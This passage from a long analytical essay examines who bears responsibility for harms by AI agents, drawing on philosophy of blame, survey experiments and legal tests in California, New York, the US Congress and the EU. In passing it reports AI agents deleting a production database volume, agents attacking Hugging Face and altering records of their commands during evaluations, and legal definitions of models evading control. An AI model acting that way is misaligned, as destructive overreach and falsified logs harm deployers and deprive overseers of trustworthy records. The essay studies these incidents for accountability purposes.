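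The study tested three ways of using a model to find the responsible agent and step in a log. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly narrowed the search to one half of what remained. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the exact step, where some methods did worse than random guessing. An engineer who relied on these methods would often look in the wrong place, and would still have a long transcript to search even when the method named the right agent.

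Better models may improve on these scores, but the definition would still limit what they could find, because the answer must always be a step taken by an agent. In the case of the deleted database, such a method could identify the delete command but not the broad credential or the missing backup. For an impossible ExploitGym task, it would have no correct answer, because the fault lay in the task and no change to any agent's actions would have led to a legitimate success.

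## Responsibility for outputs and for conditions

The delete command, the credential and the missing backup caused the data loss, but that doesn't settle who is responsible, because some causes are blameless, like the employee's request for disk space.

### What responsibility requires besides causation

The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues use this definition in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) to explain why it is hard to hold anyone accountable for the effects of software. Causation and fault can each occur without the other. Someone who injures an attacker in self-defence causes harm but may not be at fault. An administrator who issues a needlessly broad credential is at fault even if no agent ever misuses it, though there is then no harm to blame the administrator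 for.

Fault usually requires control and knowledge. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), holds that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. He imagines a NASA technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, the technician is not responsible, because he had too little control. Nobody else is responsible either, and society bears the cost.

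People are usually held responsible for what someone in their position should have foreseen, as well as for what they knew, because otherwise they could escape responsibility by not finding out. The agent at PocketOS used Crane's key. Whether his ignorance of what the key could do excuses him depends on whether he should have checked and whether Railway should have told him.

Fault also requires a norm, such as a written access policy, a professional standard or ordinary care. Norms often depend on a person's role, as with the duty to make a backup.

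A role can also make people answerable for harm that was not their fault. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, regulator or oversight committee, that can demand an explanation, pass judgment and perhaps impose sanctions. Cooper and colleagues note that the actor may be a corporate officer who did not directly cause the harm but can explain it or pay for it.

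### Four parties to one loss

Suppose four separate parties were involved in the data loss. A developer trained the model, and the company deployed it and issued the credential. The user, an employee, typed the request, and a cloud provider rented out the chips that ran the model.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could know | Norm it might have broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How readily the model issues destructive commands | Test results, but not this company's servers | Adequate testing and honest warnings |
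| Deployer | The credential and the backup | What the credential allowed and what the volume held | Its own rules on access and backups |
| User | The request, and any confirmation the harness asked for | Often little about credentials | Instructions for using the agent |
| Compute provider | Whether the model ran on its machines | Billing and usage, but rarely the content of requests | A duty to act on credible reports of abuse |

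In the ordinary version of the case, the deployer is the easiest to fault. It could easily have prevented the loss, knew what was on the server and broke its own rules. The developer had less control over this server but much more over the model, which it supplied to thousands of other companies. If its tests had shown that the model often deletes volumes without inspecting them, and it had not told customers, it would be at fault too. The deployer's carelessness would not cancel that fault, since responsibility is not a fixed quantity that the parties have to divide.

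What the developer tells customers also matters because, Matthias argues, an operating manual transfers control from manufacturer to operator by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. This principle works well for a credential, whose documentation can list every action it permits, but poorly for a language model, because no manual can list everything the model might output. A developer can still describe known faults and recommend safeguards, and a deployer who ignores that advice takes on more of the responsibility.

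The user's responsibility depends on what the harness showed them. An employee who typed a harmless request and saw nothing more is hardly at fault, but one who approved a message that named the customer volume and warned of permanent deletion had both control and knowledge.

### The neutrality argument

Companies that supply chips, networks or storage can argue that their services are neutral, so that only customers are responsible for harmful uses. The argument has roughly these steps:

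1. The provider offers the same service to everyone, and nearly all customers use it harmlessly.
2. The customer decides what to do with the service.
3. The provider does not know that this customer is using it to cause harm.
4. Someone who supplies a general service, without directing or knowing about a harmful use, breaks no norm.
5. Someone who breaks no norm is not to blame for a harm, even if it would not have happened without their contribution.
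6. The provider is therefore not to blame.

The argument is valid, and its fifth step follows from Feinberg's view of blame. But it does not show that the service made no causal difference, or that the provider is free of the duties that come with its role, such as preserving records for investigators. How far the rest holds depends on the provider. For example, three different providers might each rent chips to a customer who uses them to run AI agents that break into hospital computers.

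The first provider sees only how many chips the customer uses and whether it pays. The argument mostly succeeds in this case, but its fourth step is disputed because a provider might have a duty to find out more. If a simple identity check would have revealed a known criminal group, not knowing is a poor excuse. A duty to read everything customers run would be much harder to justify, because it would expose the private data of many harmless customers. How much checking is reasonable depends on its cost, how likely it is to find anything, and how severe the harm would be.

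A hospital sends the second provider a report with logs that trace the attacks to one account. The provider could suspend the account within an hour but does nothing. The third step is now false. The second step also no longer helps much, because although the customer still chooses its targets, the provider can stop this use of its machines. Most customers are harmless, which is a reason not to shut down the whole service but has no bearing on whether to suspend this account. An unsupported accusation would be different, because acting on it could cut off an innocent customer.

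This provider might reply that the attackers would have moved elsewhere. Every supplier could say the same, as with interchangeable AI models, but one that knowingly keeps serving the attackers still breaks a norm against assisting the attacks. Providers also often exaggerate how easily attackers can move, since moving takes time and a hospital could use even a day's delay to repair its systems.

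The third provider helps the customer split its work among many accounts so that the attacks are harder to detect. It knows the customer's purpose, has adapted its service to that purpose and no longer offers what everyone else gets, so the first three steps all fail. Its contribution is still an enabling condition, and the agents' outputs might be identical without its help. A contribution's position in the causal chain therefore doesn't settle how blameworthy the contributor is. Customization alone is weaker evidence of fault, because a customer can lie about its purpose, as the GTG-1002 group did.

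A model developer can't rely on this argument as easily as a chip supplier can. A general-purpose model has many harmless uses, but training shapes its outputs, so the developer and the customer both help determine what the service does. Legal rules for intermediaries divide some of this responsibility differently.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias thinks that learning machines create cases in which nobody can justly be held responsible. In one of his examples, an office lift that learns from traffic in the building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. She misses a meeting, and the delay costs a lot of money. Nobody programmed the lift to make this error, which arose as it adapted to the building.

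Matthias starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. The operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that does not. But a machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither can predict what it will do in a particular situation. Mistakes are also unavoidable, because the machine learns by trial and error. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

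*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates the problem for AI agents, where it is hard to blame one individual because users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over an agent's behaviour. But responsibility does not require complete control. A manager who lacks complete control over her staff can still be responsible for giving an untrained employee the keys to a dangerous machine. It may also be right to blame several people.

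Unlike the lift, current language models usually keep the same weights after release, so a developer can test the same network that customers will use. No one can predict every output, since the context keeps changing, but testers can measure how often a model makes a certain kind of mistake. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a particular machine will not fail. That is true, but people are often responsible for taking a risk even when they can't predict the particular harm. A driver who speeds through a village does not know whom he will hit. Likewise, a deployer who knows that one clean-up task in a thousand ends in a wrongful deletion has enough information to make a backup.

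Matthias partly allows for this in a footnote, where he says that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings, although he calls this "a different point". In AI incidents, this kind of responsibility is often the main issue. OpenAI could not have predicted which agents would attack Hugging Face, or how, but that does not excuse the decision to resume the evaluations after the earlier warnings.

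*The Start Button Problem* (2025) offers a more sweeping reply. If a commander activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person, the control condition still holds because he could have chosen not to activate it, so he can be blamed. Taken alone, this reasoning would also let us blame the employee who asked for more disk space, since the employee chose to start the agent. Starting a system gives someone control over whether it runs, but fault also depends on what they knew about the risk and what else they could have done. A commander who activates a weapon that has misidentified people in tests is in a very different position from one whose weapon had passed thorough tests.

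A smaller gap in responsibility remains when everyone has taken reasonable care and an AI system causes a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen. There may then be no one to blame, which resembles the loss of the Mars vehicle. Society can still arrange compensation, for instance through insurance, without pretending anyone was at fault.

### Many hands

In other cases many people had some control, but each contributed only a little. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where many officials contribute to each decision. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting software companies own their products without being liable for them. Cooper and colleagues, who include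 Nissenbaum, argue that all four are still relevant to machine learning.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson prefers to judge individuals by causal and volitional criteria, roughly what each person contributed and whether they did so willingly. He objects that blaming the person at the top or the organisation as a whole distorts the idea of responsibility. For OpenAI's evaluations, his approach means asking separately about the on-call staff who advised against stopping a run in June and the leaders who allowed testing to resume in July. The inquiry takes longer when many people are involved, but their number doesn't excuse any of them.

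Braham and van Hees distinguish two ways in which judging people individually can still leave something out. In a responsibility void, people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

The data loss could involve either problem. Suppose an administrator issues a broad credential because the storage team has assured him that backups exist, but the team has postponed the backups because a manager assured it that agents could only read data. If everyone was entitled to rely on what they were told, there may be a void, with no one responsible for the loss. If the administrator and the storage team were both careless, responsibility is fragmented. The administrator is responsible for making the deletion possible, and the storage team for making it permanent.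 A company can prevent another void by giving someone the job of checking credentials and backups together, but this would not make anyone responsible for the loss that has already happened.

### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes the blame for an accident falls mainly on the person nearest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had only limited control over a technological system takes the blame, which protects the system.

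One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the cooling water while clearing a blocked pipe. A relief valve then stuck open and water drained from the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters.

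The main reply is that operators do make mistakes. Elish accepts this, writing that the operators' actions undoubtedly led to the accident and made it worse. She objects to explanations that leave out the designers, managers and regulators who determined what the operators could see and do. It would be a misuse of the idea to excuse every operator who worked with an automated system.

A person's responsibility depends on whether they had the information, time and authority to act differently. An employee who has to approve hundreds of an agent's commands a day, each shown as a line of code, may be a crumple zone, meaning someone blamed for a failure they had little control over, but an engineer who clicks past a clear warning is not. Amazon's description of the Kiro outage as "user error" should be examined the same way, because Amazon had set the access rules.

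### Whether the AI system can be responsible

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes that when an AI agent could do significant harm, it will be useful to have ways to hold accountable either the agent or an entity associated with it, such as its owner, if one can be found. The proposal is most relevant to agents that keep operating after their owner has disappeared.

Attribution rarely requires settling whether an AI system can deserve blame. Investigators can show that a model tends to dismiss evidence that its targets are real, and its developer can retrain or withdraw it, without deciding that question. But blaming the system must not end the inquiry into people, which is the danger Nissenbaum saw in blaming the computer. Even if an AI system could be responsible for an attack, investigators would still need to examine the conduct of the people who ignored warnings about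 it.

### How people judge these cases

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, cites earlier findings that people assign some responsibility to AI systems, though less than to humans. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, examined how these judgments change with each party's role. In five online experiments, people from the UK and the US read about a theft from hundreds of bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and how well it could foresee the outcome, and also rated how likely the theft would have been without that party.

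In the basic story, a user asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack the accounts. Carro and Lagnado call this medium AI agency. With low agency the user orders the hack, and with high agency the AI chooses the goal as well. These are the average scores for causality:

| Study and story | People | Human | AI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Medium agency | 50 | 42.2 | 80.4 | |
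| 2. Low agency | 54 | 82.0 | 62.2 | |
| 2. Medium agency | 56 | 50.9 | 79.5 | |
| 2. High agency | 52 | 48.0 | 78.1 | |
| 3. AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 78 | 84.4 | 56.3 | |
| 3. AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 82 | 92.7 | 27.4 | |
| 4. Low agency; developer ignored a test result | 81 | 85.7 | 54.3 | Developer 77.9 |
| 4. Medium agency; developer did too little testing | 78 | 38.1 | 73.3 | Developer 81.8 |
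| 5. Low agency; AI described as two parts | 80 | 88.7 | Language model 51.8 | Agentic tool 56.7 |
| 5. Medium agency; AI described as two parts | 80 | 25.0 | Language model 68.7 | Agentic tool 78.4 |

When one party asked the other only for money, people saw whoever chose to hack as the main cause, whether human or AI. When one party ordered the hack and the other carried it out, people rated the human as more of a cause than the AI in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI following orders has little autonomy, whereas a human could refuse. Letting the AI choose its goal as well as its method made no significant difference.

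These ratings do not follow the but-for test. In the low-agency story of Study 4, people thought the theft would still have been fairly likely without the user (58.8 out of 100) but much less likely without the AI (23.8). Yet they rated the user as far more of a cause than the AI. In every story, the parties rank in the same order by causality as by blame. The causality ratings may therefore partly reflect judgments about who did wrong, as in the experiment with the professor and the pens.

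The paper's results text for Study 4 repeats a passage about Study 5, but its appendix gives the correct comparisons. In the medium-agency story, the developer's causal score was not significantly higher than the AI's (P = 0.058), but the developer's blame score was significantly higher, at 82.2 against 68.5 for the AI and 36.4 for the user. The paper's discussion calls the AI "significantly more blameworthy", which is true compared with the user but not with the developer.

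Carro and Lagnado also report that adding the developer lowered the user's causal score from 50.9 to 38.1, and describing the AI as two parts lowered it to 25.0. Both comparisons use the medium-agency group from Study 2 as the baseline, but that group's story included an extra paragraph about the user's plan to fund a political campaign. Study 1 used the same basic story without that paragraph, so its score of 42.2 is a better baseline, although it also comes from a separate group of people. Against that baseline, adding the developer lowers the user's score by only about 4 points, which could easily be chance. Describing the AI as two parts lowers it by about 17 points (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 28).

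The reported fall in the AI's own score, from 79.5 to 68.7, is doubtful for another reason. The lower figure is for the language model alone. The agentic tool scored 78.4, and the average of the two is 73.5.

Judgments like these can help predict how jurors, customers or voters will react to an incident. They may also matter in court, since legal decisions about causation often appeal to common sense. But they can't establish who had control in a real case, because each story states as fact that the AI "decided, autonomously" or that the user ordered the hack, and the parties to a real dispute may disagree about exactly that. The effect of describing the AI as two parts calls for particular caution. The user does the same thing in both versions, so a lower score for the user reflects how the product is described. A user's lawyers could exploit this by describing the AI system in more detail,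 and the developer's lawyers by describing it as a single tool.

Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible when the AI had chosen how to reach the goal. But Matthias's claim is about whether it is just to hold someone responsible, and a survey cannot settle that. The developer was also at fault in both versions of Study 4, either for releasing the system despite a worrying test result or for failing to test it properly. A closer test would be to describe a developer who had tested the system carefully and a user who had supervised it, and see whether people still blamed either of them.

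## Legal tests for outputs, contributions and intermediaries

Survey participants can rate an AI system's part in a theft anywhere from 0 to 100, but a court usually has to answer yes or no. Judges and legislators have written several tests for this purpose, which differ in how closely an output or service must be connected to a harm before anyone has to report the harm or pay for it.

### Four tests for causation

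If the company that lost its data sues the coding agent's vendor for negligence, it has to prove that the vendor owed it a duty of care, broke that duty and caused the loss by doing so. Courts in England and the United States have four main tests for causation.

Under the but-for test, the vendor's conduct is a cause if the company would otherwise have kept its data. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, so the company only has to show that a properly trained model would more likely than not have left the volume intact.

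American courts also use the substantial-factor test, under which conduct is a cause if it contributed significantly to the harm. The test helps when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm alone. If two vendors' agents request the deletion in the same midnight batch, each request can be a substantial factor even though neither is a but-for cause. California uses this test in most negligence cases, and its standard jury instruction requires the factor to be more than remote or trivial. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise US case law, has abandoned the phrase because it confused courts.

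Under the material-contribution test, conduct is a cause if it added more than a trivial amount to the harm. In Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw (1956), a steelworker developed lung disease from inhaling silica dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords held the employer liable because dust from that source had contributed materially to the disease. The same reasoning could apply if two AI agents fill a disk until the server crashes and data are lost.

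An intervening act is a later act by someone else that relieves the defendant of liability, usually because nobody could have foreseen it. If an engineer with a grudge reads a clear warning and approves the deletion to hurt the company, the vendor can argue that the approval broke the chain of causation. This argument is much weaker if an employee approves hundreds of commands a day without reading them, because a vendor should expect that.

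The choice of test can decide a case. In Burrage v. United States (2014), a man died after taking heroin and several other drugs. Experts testified that the heroin contributed to his death but could not say he would have lived without it. The Supreme Court held that the criminal statute, which covered deaths that result from a drug, required a but-for cause, so a contribution was not enough. Legislators writing about AI therefore have reason to choose their causal verbs carefully.

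### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents, and the larger ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act sets penalties for violations rather than compensation for victims, so its causal wording mainly affects what developers have to assess and report.

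The definition of catastrophic risk, as it stands in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws, has two causal parts. First, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute" to the harm. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Second, the incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

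- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

The first part covers the developer's activities, and the second covers the model's behaviour. Those activities include storage, so if thieves copy a model's weights from a badly protected server and use them in an attack, the developer's storage can count as a contribution even though the developer never ran the model for the thieves. A company that only rents out chips is not a frontier developer, even if its chips are necessary.

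The definition excludes model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". For this purpose, the act settles the dispute over which baseline to use for marginal risk by choosing sources other than foundation models. A developer can cite a textbook or a website, but not a competitor's model that would have given the same answer. The control group in the trial by Hong and colleagues, which had internet access but no language models, is close to this baseline.

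The exclusion covers only information, and the line between information and help is unclear. Suppose a model explains why a user's own experiment failed. The explanation may rely only on facts found in textbooks, but no textbook applies them to that user's mistake. The act also does not specify whether the exclusion applies when the public source is a web page that someone wrote with a language model.

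The act also excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. So the involvement of a harness or an attack program does not by itself remove a case from the act. However, the act is unclear about where the model stops and the other software starts. It defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include a harness supplied with the network, but its references to weights and training compute fit only the network. A fault in the developer's own harness would be part of the model's contribution under the wider reading, but part of the other software under the narrower one.

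The definitions leave "materially contribute" unexplained. Suppose a group would have needed twelve months to make a weapon from public sources, and a model's help cuts this to eight. The group would have carried out an attack anyway, so on a but-for reading the model is not a cause unless the earlier date changed who was hurt. On a reading like the one in Bonnington, the model contributed because shortening the work by four months is more than trivial help. The second reading seems better, because "contribute" normally describes one cause among several and the same definitions use "results in" and "causing" for other harms, though only a court or an amendment can settle the question.

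A but-for reading would also demand a large effect. Let p₀ be the chance of a harm without the model and p₁ the chance with it. If the harm occurs and the model never hinders anyone, the probability that the model made the difference is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − 1/RR

where RR = p₁/p₀ is the relative risk. This is more than one half only if the model at least doubles the risk, a threshold that some American courts have applied to drugs suspected of causing birth defects. For the 1.4-fold increase in success that Hong and colleagues estimated, the formula gives 29 per cent, so a novice who succeeded with a model would probably have succeeded without it. At the top of their range, 2.62, it gives 62 per cent. On a contribution reading, an increase of 40 per cent could well be material, so the same evidence could satisfy one reading and fail the other.

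The definition requires that a cyberattack lack meaningful human oversight. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, AI reportedly did most of the work, but people approved the important steps. Oddly, a similar campaign that caused a billion dollars of damage might fall outside the definition because of those approvals, even if the operators could not have carried it out without the model.

The attack on Hugging Face shows a similar limit in the reporting rules. Under SB 53, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and neither was reported. The act has a separate category for a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. The agents that altered records of their commands might fit this category, since OpenAI was testing their ability to attack programs, not their honesty.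 But the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and people could reasonably disagree about whether small, easily spotted alterations do.

### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. This definition explicitly included enabling conditions as well as causes.

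The original act also counted harm inflicted by an intervening human, but only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols. In the weapon example, the group's decision to attack would not automatically excuse the developer, but a lawyer would have to show that four months' help was substantial, that such misuse was a probable consequence of releasing the model, and that a workable safeguard would have blocked the help.

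The word "probable" would have made this hard to prove, because nearly all users of a general-purpose model are harmless. A developer may be able to foresee that somebody will eventually misuse its model even if no particular attack is probable. Still, courts and developers could tell from the rule which facts mattered.

The later version removed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which cites the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its threshold of more than 50 people and its exclusions.

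The amended bill replaces the rule on intervening humans with a provision that lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. It doesn't specify when that argument should succeed. The bill creates no right for private individuals to sue over violations, but it preserves their existing remedies. Someone injured in an AI-assisted attack would therefore have to rely on other law, such as negligence, and the court would apply the four general tests. The amendment simplifies compliance for companies that operate in both states, but it removes the only detailed guidance in either act on how to treat human misuse.

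The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has already opened its registration portal and that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours can start before a developer has firmly concluded that an incident occurred, because the developer only needs facts that support a reasonable belief that one did.

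### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill in Congress, would apply much of California's approach nationally. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It keeps the phrase "materially contribute" and all three of California's exclusions, the third of which is for lawful activity of the federal government, but makes several smaller changes that affect attribution.

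California's wording is "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, whereas the bill's is "assistance that is not publicly available". The bill's phrase does not specify who or what provides the public alternative, so a developer could argue that help is publicly available because anyone can download a competitor's model that gives it. If that argument succeeded, each new model could escape the definition because earlier ones were just as dangerous. However, the exclusion for public information, a few lines further down, still rules out foundation models as an alternative source, so the two clauses seem to set different baselines.

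The bill also adds cyber weapons to the list, which would cover some attacks that people direct, since the weapons clause does not require that humans be absent. The bill also removes the requirement of death or injury from two kinds of critical safety incident, so unauthorized access to a model's weights or a loss of control would be reportable even if it hurt nobody. This wording would make the Hugging Face attack much easier to classify as a reportable incident.

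One part of the bill directly divides responsibility between developers and auditors. The largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors, and an auditor could lose its licence if a model it had verified lacked adequate protection. The auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure was attributable to the developer not making them. This is more specific than New York's reference to another responsible person because it states what evidence would shift responsibility.

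As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. General laws, including those on negligence, would still apply.

The bill has not become law. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed only its introduction and referral to committees. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released an outline on 19 November that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, although the full text was not yet public. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte,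 who had not agreed to the changes. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

| Law or bill | Required link between developer and harm | Rule on other people's acts | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer's activities "materially contribute" | None in the definition | In force |
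| RAISE as passed in 2025 | The developer's activities "caused or materially enabled" the harm | Substantial factor, foreseeable conduct and a reasonable way to prevent the harm | Repealed and replaced |
| RAISE as amended in 2026 | Same as California | The developer may argue that others are responsible | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Same as California | None in the definition | Not passed; under revision |

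### The EU's test for serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, to report serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" lead to certain harms, and it does not require the system's contribution to be material. The harms include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

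Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, an incident or malfunction counts as a cause if preventing it would have prevented the harm "in its concrete form", or probably would have.

The words "in its concrete form" help with preemption. Suppose one agent deletes a hospital's records and another would have deleted them an hour later. Without the first deletion, there would still have been a loss, but not that loss at that time, so the first deletion passes the test. The wording doesn't help if both requests take effect in the same midnight batch, because removing either one leaves the loss unchanged. It also risks including too much, since almost anything that changes when a harm happens changes its concrete form.

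That risk is smaller here because the test removes the incident or malfunction, not every condition behind the harm. The natural comparison is with a system that works properly. For example, if software misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment, the comparison is with a correct reading. The provider can't avoid reporting by showing that a hospital without any AI would have made the same mistake.

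The doctor's decision doesn't break the causal link either. In all the draft's examples of indirect causation, a person or organisation acts on the output, as when a bank refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score. But the draft limits causation to the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and excludes incidents due to users' unexpected errors. A doctor who trusts a wrong reading also makes an error, but one the provider should expect. The case would be harder if a doctor used software intended for adults on a child. Whether the provider has to report the harm could then depend on how clear its instructions were and how often doctors had done this before.

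A missing backup can make a data loss reportable. The draft counts the loss of essential records, such as patient data, as irreversible if nobody can reliably restore them. The same delete command could therefore cause a serious incident at a hospital without a backup, but at one with a good backup it would do so only if it led to some other listed harm. If it is still unclear after two days whether a serious disruption of infrastructure is irreversible, the provider should send an initial report.

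The draft leaves out general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose providers have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office. The final wording may also differ from the draft. In July 2026 the EU's Omnibus law postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the AI Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 73 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so it will probably have no practical effect until those dates.

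### Preserving the evidence

Investigators can't apply any of these tests if the system has changed since the incident and nobody kept a copy. Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before carrying out an investigation that alters the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance applies this duty to any change that could impair the authorities' assessment, which would include some repairs. It mentions software updates, hardware replacements, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files.

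This need not delay an urgent repair. The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't have to wait for their approval, and it can save the old version before installing a new one. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is an example of such a repair. If Railway had provided a high-risk AI system, it could have recorded the old settings, notified the authority and introduced the delay the same day.

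Evidence is harder to preserve when an agent revises its own prompts and memory, because the evidence changes as the agent runs. The provider would have to stop the agent or save its state immediately. It would also have to keep the exact model and harness, because without them nobody could do the kind of rerun that led Anthropic to revise its explanation of the Mythos 5 incident.

The reporting sections in California and New York don't require a developer to keep the system unchanged. In both states, a developer that redacts a published safety document has to keep the unredacted version for five years, but that rule doesn't cover an agent's logs. Under American law, a party generally has to preserve evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and federal courts can penalise a party that loses electronic records it should have kept. If an incident seems minor at first, a company may delete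 the logs as a matter of routine before that duty begins.

Early reports will also contain mistakes about causes. OpenAI published its technical report about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, long after New York's 72-hour or California's 15-day reporting deadline would have passed. Both states allow amended reports, so a developer can report an incident before it knows the cause.

### Components and related services

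Compensation in the EU will increasingly depend on Directive 2024/2853 on product liability. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove negligence. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet.

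The directive defines a component broadly enough to include software and related services. A related service is a digital service connected with a product in such a way that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The supply of traffic data to a navigation system is an example. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for defects caused by such components if the components are within its control, and the maker of the defective component can also be liable.

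Suppose a household robot relies on another company's language model. A defect in the model makes the robot leave a hot pan where a child can reach it, and the child is burned. The family can claim against the robot's manufacturer, which chose the model, and against the model's supplier. If both are liable, either may have to pay the full amount, and they can then settle their shares between themselves. The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the robot's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. This resembles the distinction between an output and its conditions, but a victim does not have to divide the harm between them to be compensated.

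The directive's recitals exclude internet access from related services because the manufacturer does not control it. However, a robot that becomes dangerous when its connection fails may itself be defective, since its manufacturer should have planned for the failure. Rented computing power is harder to classify. The robot can't work without it, which fits the definition of a related service, but the provider may know no more about the robot than an internet provider would.

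The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Courts can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and they presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply. When technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts can also presume either or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. A company that has kept good logs can more easily rebut these presumptions.

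The directive would not help the company with the deleted database, because only natural persons can claim under it and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. The company would have to rely on its contract or on negligence. A private customer whose coding agent destroyed family photographs might have a claim under the directive.

### Providers of general services

Two US Supreme Court rulings limit the liability of companies whose services other people misuse. Both concern secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for another party's wrong. Secondary liability requires more than a causal contribution to that wrong.

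Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) arose from a 2017 attack by the Islamic State group that killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a statute on aiding and abetting terrorism. They argued that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that recommendation algorithms had spread its posts. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had offered the same services to everyone, their algorithms treated the group's content like any other, and nothing linked them closely to this attack. They had failed to remove the group, but the Court would not treat inaction as assistance without an independent duty to act.

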